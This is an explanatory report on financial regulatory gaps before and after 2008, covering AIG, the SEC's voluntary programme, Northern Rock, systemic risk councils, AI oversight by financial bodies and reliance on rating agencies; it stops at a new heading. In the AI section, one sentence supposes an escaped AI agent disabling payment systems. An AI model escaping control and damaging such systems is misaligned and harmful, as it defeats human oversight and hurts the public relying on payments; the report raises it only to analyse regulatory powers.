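Before the 2008 crisis, almost a dozen federal agencies shared financial supervision with regulators in every state. Which of them supervised a company depended mostly on its licence and much less on the risks it took.

| Part of the financial system | Main supervisors |
|---|---|
| Banks | Federal Reserve (the central bank), Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, state agencies |
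| Thrifts (savings banks that mainly make home loans) and the companies that own them | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) |
| Securities firms | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Futures trading | Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) |
| Insurers | State insurance departments |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored buyers of mortgages | Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight |
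| Mortgage lenders that were not banks | State agencies; Federal Trade Commission for consumer protection |

One group could own businesses in several of these rows. A holding company, which exists mainly to own other companies, headed such a group, and its supervisor was supposed to monitor the entire group. No agency had a legal duty to monitor the financial system as a whole.

### AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

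American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance organisation, with more than $1 trillion in assets and customers in over 130 countries. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to cover the loss if a borrower fails to repay a loan or bond. By the end of 2005 the subsidiary had about $80 billion of commitments on securities built largely from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records.

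AIG held no reserves against these promises. But its contracts required it to hand over cash if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG, and by September 2008 both had happened. On 16 September the Federal Reserve lent the company $85 billion to keep it from failing. Official commitments specific to AIG peaked at about $182 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. The company later repaid all the Federal Reserve's loans.

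The OTS supervised AIG because the company owned a thrift with $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group*, Finn (2010), a regional director at the OTS, defended the agency. He said that Congress had given the OTS authority over holding companies mainly to stop them from harming their thrifts, and that AIG's thrift had never done business with Financial Products. No agency regulated credit default swaps, and the OTS had never had a mandate to protect the financial system.

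The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the government's rescues for Congress, thought the OTS had both the power and the duty to notice AIG's risks and make the company reduce them. In the same report, the panel wrote, based on a conversation with OTS staff, that the swaps were outside the agency's authority. These statements can both be true because the OTS could examine the holding company that had guaranteed all of the swaps, even though nobody could set rules for the swaps themselves.

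The OTS had even sought a bigger role in supervising AIG. European law required foreign financial groups operating in Europe to have a home-country supervisor for the whole group, and the OTS worked to persuade European officials that it could fill that role for AIG. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, the chapter of its report on AIG, the OTS promised continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries. European officials accepted the OTS as the group's supervisor in January 2007. Finn replied that their acceptance added nothing to the agency's powers under American law, which is true, but the OTS had still told European officials that it was supervising AIG.

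The OTS did look at Financial Products several times. In March 2006 it reported weaknesses in stress testing and risk management to AIG's board, and in early 2007 it advised the company to revisit its modeling assumptions. In July 2007, after a limited review of the swaps, the OTS concluded that the risk was too small to measure and postponed a closer look until the following year because it lacked time and staff. A week later Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for cash. The OTS downgraded AIG's rating in March 2008 but began an in-depth review of the swaps only ten days before AIG asked for a rescue. John Reich, a former director of the OTS, told the commission that supervising all of AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant".

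The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no authority over AIG but judged the company's position better than the OTS, which supervised it. When officials from the two agencies met in August 2008, a month before AIG's rescue, the OTS said it was generally comfortable with AIG's access to cash. The New York Fed disagreed, and one of its analysts soon listed six reasons for concern, including the cash AIG would owe after a downgrade.

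AIG is therefore mainly a case of unused authority, although authority over the swaps themselves was missing. It is less clear that the OTS could have ordered AIG to hold more capital. Finn asked Congress to give future supervisors of such groups the power to impose capital requirements and restrict activities, which suggests that he thought his agency lacked it. But the OTS would have a much stronger claim to have lacked that power if it had demanded more capital and AIG had refused. The OTS did have to answer for its oversight afterwards. Its acting director told a Senate committee in 2009 that it should accept "some responsibility and accountability", according to Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*. Congress later abolished the agency.

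### The SEC's voluntary programme

Congress had given no agency explicit authority over the holding companies of the largest investment banks. In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, and became the main supervisor of five of them: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Joining allowed the banks to calculate the capital of their brokerage businesses with their own mathematical models. It also gave them the group-wide supervisor they needed to satisfy the same European law that had led the OTS to supervise AIG.

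A team of three SEC staff, from an office of about 13, monitored each bank, and a separate office of seven inspected them. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), staff knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, had borrowed heavily, and had too few risk managers with expertise in mortgages. They did not make the bank reduce its holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks before completing its inspections.

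Bear Stearns ran out of lenders in March 2008, and the New York Fed had to finance its sale to JPMorgan Chase. Six months later, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and the last two members of the SEC's voluntary supervision programme became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC chairman, announced the programme's end and said in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the fact that neither the SEC nor any other agency had the legal authority to make banks take part, so they could leave whenever they liked.

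His own staff undercut this explanation. The division that ran the programme told the inspector general that it had always claimed broad authority to make a member raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. A member could have left, but it would have lost its favourable capital treatment and put its European business at risk. The SEC could therefore have pressed the banks much harder than it did. It lacked authority before 2004, but after that the problem was mainly that it did not use the authority it had.

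The same division more persuasively pointed out that Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed, and that the SEC had based its capital standard on the international one that ordinary banks used. The division compared itself to someone who builds a ten-foot levee where the standard is eight feet and then faces a fifteen-foot surge. It also complained that the inspector general's expert had spent only three hours with its staff. The SEC Office of Inspector General did not claim that the defects it found had caused the collapse. Even so, a supervisor that knew about a bank's concentration in mortgages could have asked the bank to reduce it without waiting for a new international standard.

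### The derivatives exemption of 2000

Credit default swaps are over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, publicly asked whether her agency should regulate these derivatives more closely. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected, and Congress barred the CFTC for several months from making new rules. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 then exempted most of these contracts from regulation by both the CFTC and the SEC.

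The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that this deregulation effectively ended federal and state regulation of the contracts, including any requirement to hold capital or collateral against them. State insurance departments could not regulate credit default swaps as insurance, although they worked in much the same way. If the departments had been able to, AIG would have needed reserves and could not have sold protection to speculators. The Congressional Oversight Panel reported that the market for credit default swaps grew from almost nothing in 2001 to more than $60 trillion in 2007. That figure is the face value of the debts covered, which greatly exceeds what sellers could realistically lose.

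This is the clearest case of missing authority. A regulator tried to claim authority over the subject, other regulators opposed her, and Congress settled the dispute by law. Because the gap did not come from neglect, William Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons, in which each regulator leaves a shared problem to the others, explains little about it. But the act left agencies with their power over the companies that traded derivatives, so a bank supervisor could still ask a bank what it had promised to pay and to whom.

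### The mortgage power that the Federal Reserve did not use

In 1994 Congress allowed the Federal Reserve to ban unfair or deceptive mortgage practices by any lender, including companies that were not banks. Those companies made about half of all subprime loans, a market that peaked at about $625 billion in 2005. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent lending standards the prime example of the neglect that led to the crisis, and said no other body had the power to set them.

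The Federal Reserve tightened its rules in 2001, but the change covered only about 1% of subprime loans. It adopted broad rules in July 2008, to take effect in October 2009, by which time the subprime market had collapsed. Edward Gramlich, one of its governors, had raised the subject in a March 2001 speech on predatory lending, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cites in the notes to its report. Alan Greenspan, the chairman until 2006, later said that policing so many small lenders would have been a huge undertaking and might have cut off credit to people who deserved it.

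Rules alone would not have been enough, because the Federal Trade Commission and the states would have had to enforce them against independent lenders, which no federal agency regularly inspected. Gramlich (2007), in *Booms and Busts*, compared the subprime market to "a city with a murder law, but no cops on the beat". Still, only the Federal Reserve had the power to make national rules, and it left most of that authority unused for 14 years, so waiting for other agencies cannot explain its inaction.

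Some regulators with less power acted sooner. North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending in 1999, and other states followed. In 2004 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, declared that such laws did not bind those banks or their subsidiaries. A higher authority displaced a local rule without an equally strict replacement, as also happened when Hawaiian counties tried to regulate genetically engineered crops.

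### Northern Rock and the question of who was in charge

Britain, by contrast, began merging its financial regulators in 1997 into a single body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and securities firms. A written agreement made the FSA responsible for individual firms, the Bank of England for the stability of the whole financial system, and the Treasury for legislation and keeping Parliament informed.

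Northern Rock was a mortgage bank with about £100 billion in assets. Ordinary savers supplied 63% of its funds in 1997 but only 22% by the end of 2006, when it borrowed most of the rest in financial markets. Those markets seized up on 9 August 2007. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency help, and the next morning savers queued outside its branches. Britain had not seen a run on a retail bank for more than a century. On 17 September Alistair Darling, the finance minister, promised to guarantee the deposits, and in February 2008 the government nationalised the bank.

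Parliament's Treasury Committee published *The Run on the Rock* in January 2008. It held Northern Rock's directors chiefly to blame and found that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had systematically failed in its duty to supervise the bank. The FSA's internal auditors reached a similar conclusion in March. They found that supervisors had rarely met the bank and had not pressed its managers on what would happen if markets stopped lending. Responsibility for the bank had passed through three heads of department in under three years. The FSA had also allowed up to 36 months between full assessments and had not set the bank a programme for reducing its risks. Up to August 2007, a single agency had the duty, the information and the power to act, but did not use its authority.

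After that date two other failures appeared. No public body had special legal powers to take over a failing bank and protect its depositors. It was also unclear who should lead, because the written agreement divided tasks among three institutions without putting any of them in command during a crisis. More than a month passed between the freezing of the markets and the run. The Treasury Committee did not want to dismantle the three-way system, but it asked for clearer leadership and a single authority to deal with failing banks.

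Northern Rock is the only one of these five cases in which confusion over which institution was in charge was a major factor, and only once the emergency had begun. Such confusion does the most harm when several institutions have to make a decision within days. In the years before the emergency, when there was ample time to require a safer business model, everyone knew which supervisor was responsible for doing so.

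### Does fragmentation explain the failures?

If fragmentation was the main cause, countries with fewer supervisors should have done better. Hillman (2009), testifying for GAO, examined Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. GAO chose these countries because they had advanced markets and illustrated changes in regulation, so they aren't a representative sample, but they do allow some useful comparisons.

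| Country | Structure in 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost a dozen federal agencies, plus the states | Lehman Brothers failed; government rescued AIG and put capital into hundreds of banks |
| UK | One supervisor for banks, insurers and securities firms | Run on Northern Rock; government put £37 billion into three large banks in October 2008 |
| Sweden | One supervisor, as in the UK | No large bank failed; state took over one small investment bank |
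| Australia | One agency for financial soundness, another for conduct | No large bank failed; government guaranteed deposits and bank borrowing |
| Netherlands | Central bank for soundness, another agency for conduct | State bought the Dutch parts of Fortis for €16.8 billion and put €10 billion into ING |
| Canada | One federal supervisor for banks; provinces and territories regulated securities | No bank failed or took public capital; C$32 billion of short-term debt froze in August 2007 |

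The UK and Sweden had similar regulatory structures but very different results, as did Australia and the Netherlands, so the number of agencies can't have decided the outcome by itself. In Canada, a single supervisor limited the total assets of the big banks to about 20 times their capital, and those banks came through the crisis well. But securities regulation was split among 13 provinces and territories, and the short-term debt that froze in 2007 lay largely in this fragmented part of the system, outside the bank supervisor's reach.

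Other differences could explain these results just as well. Australia was selling minerals to a booming China, and its supervisor had become stricter after a large insurer, HIH, collapsed in 2001. Sweden had gone through a banking crisis in the early 1990s. Canadian banks kept more of their mortgages instead of selling them, and had to insure the riskier ones. Half a dozen countries are too few to separate the effect of regulatory structure from these other differences.

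AIG also suffered large losses in its insurance business, the best-supervised part of the group. Besides selling swaps, AIG lent out securities belonging to its insurers and invested much of the cash in mortgage securities. At its peak this business had about $90 billion in assets, somewhat more than the swap commitments. State insurance departments had clear authority over the insurers and, according to Finn, had approved the agreements that governed the investments. By the end of September 2008 about $40 billion of mortgage securities in the programme were worth $23.5 billion. The state departments had been pressing AIG to reduce the exposure, but the losses still helped bring the company down.

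The Congressional Oversight Panel also doubted that even a more coherent set of regulators would have prevented risks that AIG's own managers failed to understand.

### Belief, lobbying and the missing overview

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put much of the blame on a widespread faith that markets correct themselves and that financial firms can police themselves. *The Turner Review* (2009), by FSA chairman Adair Turner, described a similar philosophy behind British supervision. This belief explains more of these cases than fragmentation does. It can account for the decision to exempt derivatives, and also for the Federal Reserve's unused power and the light supervision of Northern Rock, which each involved only one agency. But officials may profess a belief because it excuses them from a difficult task, and the internal records can't fully settle whether the belief or the wish to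 avoid the task came first.

The financial industry also spent about $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008, though many officials already agreed with it. Fragmented regulation gave the industry another advantage, because a company could change its supervisor by changing its licence. Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, moved its bank from the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in March 2007. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission accused AIG of choosing the OTS because it was weak. This is harder to prove because AIG founded its Financial Products unit in 1987, more than a decade before it had a thrift.

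There was an accountability gap at the level of the whole system. In a statement on AIG, the U.S. Treasury said that regulators in 20 states, more than 130 foreign governments and the OTS all supervised some part of the company, yet nobody was adequately aware of what was going on there. Turner found the same gap in Britain, where the Bank of England concentrated on interest rates and the FSA on individual firms. He wrote that the analysis of risks across the system "fell between two stools". Assigning that analysis to someone might not have been enough, though. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had the staff to study the mortgage market, yet in the summer of 2007 the heads of both assured the public that the trouble would stay contained.

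Four of the commission's ten members dissented, all of them Republicans. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas listed ten essential causes, including a worldwide credit bubble, and objected that "not everything that went wrong during the financial crisis caused the crisis", as Courthouse News quotes them. The three also noted that large firms had failed in several European countries with different regulators. Peter Wallison blamed government support for risky home loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*. On either account, the division of work among regulators was at most a secondary cause.

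The gaps probably do more to explain how the crisis spread than why it began. It began with bad mortgages and with banks that depended on short-term borrowing, and in both areas an agency had power that it did not use. The exemption for derivatives let AIG build up obligations that few outsiders could see. Officials couldn't tell who would fail next because nobody had to add up such exposures. A month before Lehman's bankruptcy, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what risks the bank's derivatives contracts posed to others.

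Some of the regulatory gap at AIG outlasted the crisis. *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), by the inspector general for the bank rescue programme (SIGTARP), reports that AIG still ran a non-insurance financial business in July 2012. The OTS no longer existed, and the Federal Reserve would become AIG's main regulator only if a further official decision brought the company under its supervision.

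## Systemic risk councils: what they were given and what they did

After the 2008 crisis, many governments set up systemic risk councils, which are committees of regulators that look for risks that cross their separate mandates. *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) reports that 12 of 58 countries had such a committee before the crisis and 47 had one in 2017. The committees are responsible for watching the whole system, a job nobody had when AIG was selling its swaps, but fewer of them can act on the risks they find.

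### Four designs

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation between countries. In 2010, the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the European Union passed a law setting up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). The statute for the UK's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which is part of the Bank of England, took effect on 1 April 2013, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026).

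| | FSOC (US) | ESRB (EU) | FPC (UK) | FSB (international) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who decide | Treasury secretary (chair), eight other agency heads, one insurance expert | European Central Bank, national central banks, EU supervisors, European Commission, advisers | Bank of England governor (chair), other Bank officials, head of the FCA, outside experts | Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 economies and the EU; international bodies |
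| Legal duty | Identify risks to US financial stability and respond to threats | Monitor risks to the EU financial system and help prevent them | Identify, monitor and reduce risks to the UK financial system | None; its charter creates no legal obligations |
| Access to data | Member agencies and a research office with subpoena power | Mostly aggregate data from EU and national authorities; data on single firms on reasoned request | Data from the Bank and the financial regulators | Whatever members share |
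| Strongest power | Place a non-bank firm under the Federal Reserve | Warnings, and recommendations to comply or explain | Binding directions to two regulators; sets one capital requirement itself | Recommendations, standards and published reviews of members |
| Who answers for failure | Treasury secretary, before Congress | Chair, before the European Parliament | Governor and members, before Parliament | Nobody in law; it reports to the G20 |

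"Comply or explain" means that the body receiving a recommendation must follow it or give its reasons for refusing. FSOC can similarly recommend that one of its member regulators tighten its rules on a risky activity, and the regulator must do so or explain within 90 days why it won't.

The FPC comes closest to owning a risk under the four-part test, at least for banks. FSOC has a duty, good information and a chair who must testify, but it usually has to persuade a member agency to act. Its one strong power applies to individual firms.

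### How FSOC designates a firm

Congress gave FSOC the power to designate firms largely because of AIG. A designated firm comes under Federal Reserve supervision and must meet stricter standards, even if it owns no bank. According to the council's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the law allows designation if either the firm's financial distress or its size, connections or mix of activities could threaten US financial stability. Designation requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury secretary, who therefore has a veto.

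Under guidance that the council issued in 2012, a designation went through these steps:

1. Staff screened for firms with at least $50 billion in assets and at least one other warning sign, such as $20 billion of debt.
2. They analysed the selected firms using public information and regulators' data.
3. They notified the firms that still caused concern and asked them for internal data.
4. The council voted on a proposed designation, and the firm could ask for a hearing.
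5. The council took a final vote. The firm then had 30 days to sue.

The council had to review each designation every year. It designated four firms:

| Firm | Designated | Freed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council voted 6–3 to release it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council released it after it sold most of its lending business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013, by 7–2 | October 2018 | Council released it |
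| MetLife | December 2014, by 9–1 | March 2016 | Court overturned the designation |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation works, because the firm shed much of the business that had made it dangerous and the council then lifted its designation. But its parent company had also decided to concentrate on making engines and turbines, so GE Capital might have shrunk anyway.

MetLife, a large life insurer, sued over its designation. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the council had acted arbitrarily. The council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a firm was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and asked only what damage would follow. It had not adequately shown how losses at MetLife would spread to other firms. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company,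 and the judge thought an agency can't tell whether a rule is appropriate without looking at its cost. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning.

Much of the later argument over designation is about whether to estimate a firm's likelihood of distress. Supporters point out that regulating a firm brings little benefit if it would almost certainly never have failed. Opponents reply that nobody can estimate the odds of a rare event well, and AIG's own supervisor badly misjudged them in 2007. If the council has to wait until a firm's failure looks likely, it may also act too late for stricter supervision to help.

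FSOC has changed its position on this question with each change of administration. Under the "activities-based approach" it adopted in 2019, it would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky practice wherever it occurred, and would consider single firms only if that failed. It also required itself to estimate the likelihood of distress and weigh costs against benefits before designating a firm. It removed these requirements in 2023. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said that a designation under the 2019 guidance could have taken six years.

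In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach, according to the U.S. Treasury. The law firm Debevoise wrote in its briefing *Back to the Future* (2026) that the changes would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) traces the proposed cost-benefit test to the 2019 guidance and the MetLife ruling. The council would also have to find a threat of "severe damage" to the wider economy, a higher bar than in 2023, and would tell a firm how to avoid designation. By July the council had reviewed public comments but had not finished the guidance.

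The proposal could also help when no agency has a clear lead. In certain cases the council would write to an existing regulator about a risk and ask it to reply by a set date with the actions it proposed to take. The regulator could then hardly claim that it had thought another agency was dealing with the matter, though it could still reply that it planned to do very little.

### A binding direction in Britain

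The FPC has used its power of direction on the leverage ratio, a bank's capital as a share of everything it owns or has lent. Other capital rules let banks hold less capital against assets that look safe, so they offer little protection if those assets turn out to be risky. The leverage ratio does not adjust for how risky assets look. In 2014 the committee asked for authority over the ratio, and Parliament granted it in April 2015. That July the committee directed the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank's supervisory arm, to hold the largest British banks and building societies to a minimum of 3%, plus additional buffers. The PRA had no right to refuse. It consulted on the details, and its rules took effect in January 2016.

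The process took about nine months once the committee had the power. MetLife's designation took well over a year and then failed in court, but the two cases differ in ways that favoured the British committee. It was directing a regulator that already supervised the banks, whereas FSOC was trying to put an unwilling company under a new supervisor. The Bank's governor also chaired both the committee and the PRA's board, so a serious disagreement between the committee and the PRA was unlikely. The committee can direct only the PRA and the FCA, and only on subjects the Treasury has specified with Parliament's approval.

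### Which committees use their tools

Researchers can use the countercyclical capital buffer to compare councils across countries. The buffer is extra capital that banks must hold when risks are building up, and that authorities can release in a downturn so that banks keep lending. Raising it is unpopular because banks and borrowers bear the cost during a boom, and nobody can observe a crisis that was prevented.

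Edge and Liang sorted the 47 committees by whether each had a basis in law, a designated chair, a voting process, and tools such as setting the buffer or issuing comply-or-explain recommendations. Only 13 had all four. In the weakest group, also of 13, most committees had no formal legal basis, few voted and only two had tools. The researchers then used data on 54 countries from 2015 to 2019 to estimate the probability that a country had set its buffer above zero in a given year. Fourteen countries did so at some point.

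| Type of committee | Average number of member agencies | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest group | 21% | 50% | 12% |
| Weakest group | 7% | 18% | 3% |

Countries with strong committees also responded more to rapid credit growth. When credit growth was one standard deviation above average for two successive years, the probability of raising capital requirements rose from 21% to 50% in the strongest group and from 7% to 18% in the weakest. This suggests that the strong committees were responding to risk, not merely raising requirements whenever they could.

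The estimated probability varied even more with who held authority over the buffer. It was 45–50% where a committee or finance ministry set the buffer, or a committee formally advised on it, and 13–18% where the central bank or bank regulator set it. Edge and Liang suggest that a body with a new job has to build a regular process for judging risk, while an existing regulator may treat the buffer as an addition to its usual work.

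Countries with committees of more than three agencies were less likely to use the buffer than countries with a single responsible agency and no committee. Of the 47 committees, 29 were that large. The result fits both the volunteer's dilemma and the arithmetic of joint approval, and the data can't distinguish between them. Large committees might also reflect complicated financial systems, although Edge and Liang found no sign of this when they controlled for how developed a country's financial markets were.

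The most serious objection is that countries badly hurt in 2008 may have wanted both strong committees and more bank capital. Edge and Liang accounted for the cost of each country's banking crisis, and also modelled the choice of a strong committee and the use of the buffer together, and the effect of strong committees remained. When they left out Britain and France, the only two countries whose committees set the buffer directly, the estimated probability fell only from 21% to 18%, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (t = 1.63). Strong committees made no difference to the extra capital that countries required of their most important banks, which is a one-off decision that follows a detailed international formula.

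The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), kept the main results on strong committees and direct authority. Its sample still has few users of the buffer, and it measures action, whether or not the action was wise. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the buffer (Federal Reserve, 2016), so FSOC cannot raise it. The Federal Reserve kept it at zero throughout the years Edge and Liang studied.

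Edge and Liang also considered why politicians create these committees. Politicians might want experts to handle a difficult technical task, in which case they should give the committee tools. Or they might want to show angry voters that they have responded to a crisis, in which case a committee with a good name and regular meetings would be enough. The strong committees fit the first motive, but most of the 47 look closer to the second.

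### Money-market funds in March 2020

A money-market fund invests in short-term debt and lets investors withdraw cash any day. The first to withdraw get all their money back and the rest bear any loss, so fear of losses can quickly start a run. One large American fund failed this way in September 2008, and the Treasury had to guarantee the others.

FSOC identified the risk clearly. In November 2012, after the SEC had failed to agree on reforms, the council proposed formal recommendations to it. The SEC then resumed its own work and adopted new rules in 2014, and the council never issued final recommendations. This is probably the best example of FSOC getting a reluctant member to act.

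Part of the SEC's solution made the problem worse. The new rules allowed certain funds to charge fees or suspend withdrawals when their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in prime funds that serve institutions, partly because they wanted to leave before a fund reached that limit. On 18 March the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending to support the funds, with Treasury backing. The SEC removed the funds' power to suspend withdrawals in 2023.

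Regulators knew about the danger and the responsible agency used its authority, but its remedy was weak and partly counterproductive. An accountability gap therefore does not explain this episode.

### British pension funds in 2022

Many British pension schemes used liability-driven investment funds, which borrow to buy government bonds so that the value of a scheme's assets moves in line with the pensions it owes. When bond prices fall, the lenders ask for more collateral. On 23 September 2022 the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, and bond prices fell sharply. The funds began selling bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds, and by 14 October it had bought £19.3 billion worth.

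The FPC had looked at borrowing by pension funds in 2018 and called for better monitoring, but the tests at the time covered a much smaller movement in bond prices, and nobody then required the funds to prepare for a bigger one. Responsibility was divided. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, the FCA oversaw the fund managers, and most of the funds were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg.

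The committee had found the risk four years before the crisis. It could direct the PRA and the FCA on the listed subjects, but it could only make recommendations to The Pensions Regulator. Although that regulator was the body closest to the pension schemes, it had no remit to consider financial stability. In March 2023 the committee recommended that the regulator should have such a remit and should set minimum levels of resilience for the funds in which schemes invest.

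### US regional banks in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets, much of it in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. Signature Bank failed on 12 March and First Republic on 1 May.

The underlying danger was public, since the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had reported that American banks had about $690 billion of unrealised losses on bonds and similar securities in the third quarter of 2022. Supervisors also knew about Silicon Valley Bank's particular weaknesses and had 31 unresolved criticisms of it when it failed. A Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had been slow to recognise how serious the problems were and had not done enough to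 make the bank fix them.

FSOC again did not use its authority, and it had little to add because the bank already had a supervisor. Its members instead used their own powers over a single weekend. The Treasury secretary approved protection for all deposits at the first two banks, on the recommendation of the two federal agencies responsible, and the Federal Reserve offered banks new loans against their bonds. Regular council meetings may have made it easier to act that quickly, though officials from the same agencies had also arranged weekend rescues in 2008, before the council existed.

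### What the councils have done about AI

All four councils, or people working for them, have taken up AI, mainly as a risk to finance. FSOC has an AI Working Group and has held four roundtables with companies, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of its July meeting. In September the council judged the financial system resilient, discussed household finances, fraud and simpler bank regulation, and approved a $9.3 million budget for the next fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

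The Federal Reserve, one of its members, sounded more worried. In November it reported that 87% of 23 market contacts had named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The largest American bank groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. Before 2008, nobody had to produce combined figures of this kind. Barr, who remains on the Federal Reserve's board, gave a speech on the subject that month (2026), his fourth on AI in a year.

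In December 2025 the ESRB's scientific advisers published a report on AI and systemic risk. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) describes the report's advice as a "thoughtful and measured policy approach" that might include changes to the rules for banks and other financial firms. But Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues say in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a summary of the report, that the views are their own. The report is expert advice, so no authority has to follow it or explain why not.

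The FSB published final guidance on 15 October 2026. It recommends twelve practices to financial firms, four on company-wide governance and eight on managing AI from first use to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The final text recommends closer human oversight of AI agents in high-risk uses, with clear triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The guidance is not binding, though national regulators may build it into their own rules.

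The Bank of England warned in July that rapid advances in AI had increased the risks from cyber attacks and high share prices, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). Britain's Treasury has a power similar to designation. It can name a technology supplier a "critical third party", which allows the financial regulators to set and enforce rules for the services it provides to banks and other financial firms. The law dates from 2023, but as of April 2026 the Treasury had not named any supplier. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, said the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A minister told her committee to expect the first decisions before the end of the year.

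If the Treasury designated an AI developer, regulators could deal with failures in the services that banks buy from it, but they would have no general authority over how it trains or tests its models. FSOC is similarly limited. It could lawfully warn that an escaped AI agent might disable payment systems, because its purposes include finding risks that arise "outside the financial services marketplace". But it can designate only firms that get at least 85% of their revenue or assets from financial activities, which rules out an AI developer. Its members could tell banks to strengthen their defences or limit their lending to the developer, and the SEC could demand disclosures if the developer's shares were publicly traded, but none of them could order the developer to stop a dangerous test.

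A council of today's American AI bodies would have the same problem. It could combine their information, ask one of them to lead, and record who had ignored a warning. These steps help if a member has the necessary power. Otherwise, the council can only tell the legislature what is missing, as the FPC did for pension funds after the Bank had spent £19.3 billion.

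## Reliance on private assessors: credit ratings, aircraft certification and AI audits

A council of regulators can combine only what its members know, and they learn much of it from private firms. A private assessor is a non-government party whose judgement a regulator relies on, such as a rating agency, a manufacturer's own certification staff or a hired AI auditor. Assessors often have skills and staff that the regulator lacks, but relying on them can divide responsibility for a risk. The assessor has the information while the public body keeps the power to act, so each can blame the other after a failure.

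### How credit ratings became rules

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, usually on a scale with AAA at the top. John Moody began selling ratings of railway bonds to investors in 1909. Ratings had little official weight until 1936, when the Comptroller of the Currency barred national banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds if the rating came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC did not define the term, and its staff granted the status by letter for three decades. Other regulators used the label in their own rules on banks, insurers and money-market funds. In *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), the economist Lawrence White described the result as private judgements with the force of law.

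A high credit rating could sharply reduce the capital a bank had to hold. From 2001, an American bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA-rated securities built from such loans. A bank could therefore cut its required capital by 60% by selling its mortgages and buying highly rated securities made from other lenders' mortgages. The rules relied on the ratings, so no official had to decide that those particular securities were safe.

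The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences" more than information. If he was right, an agency could become less accurate without losing customers, because they would still need its ratings to comply with regulations.

### Who paid for the ratings

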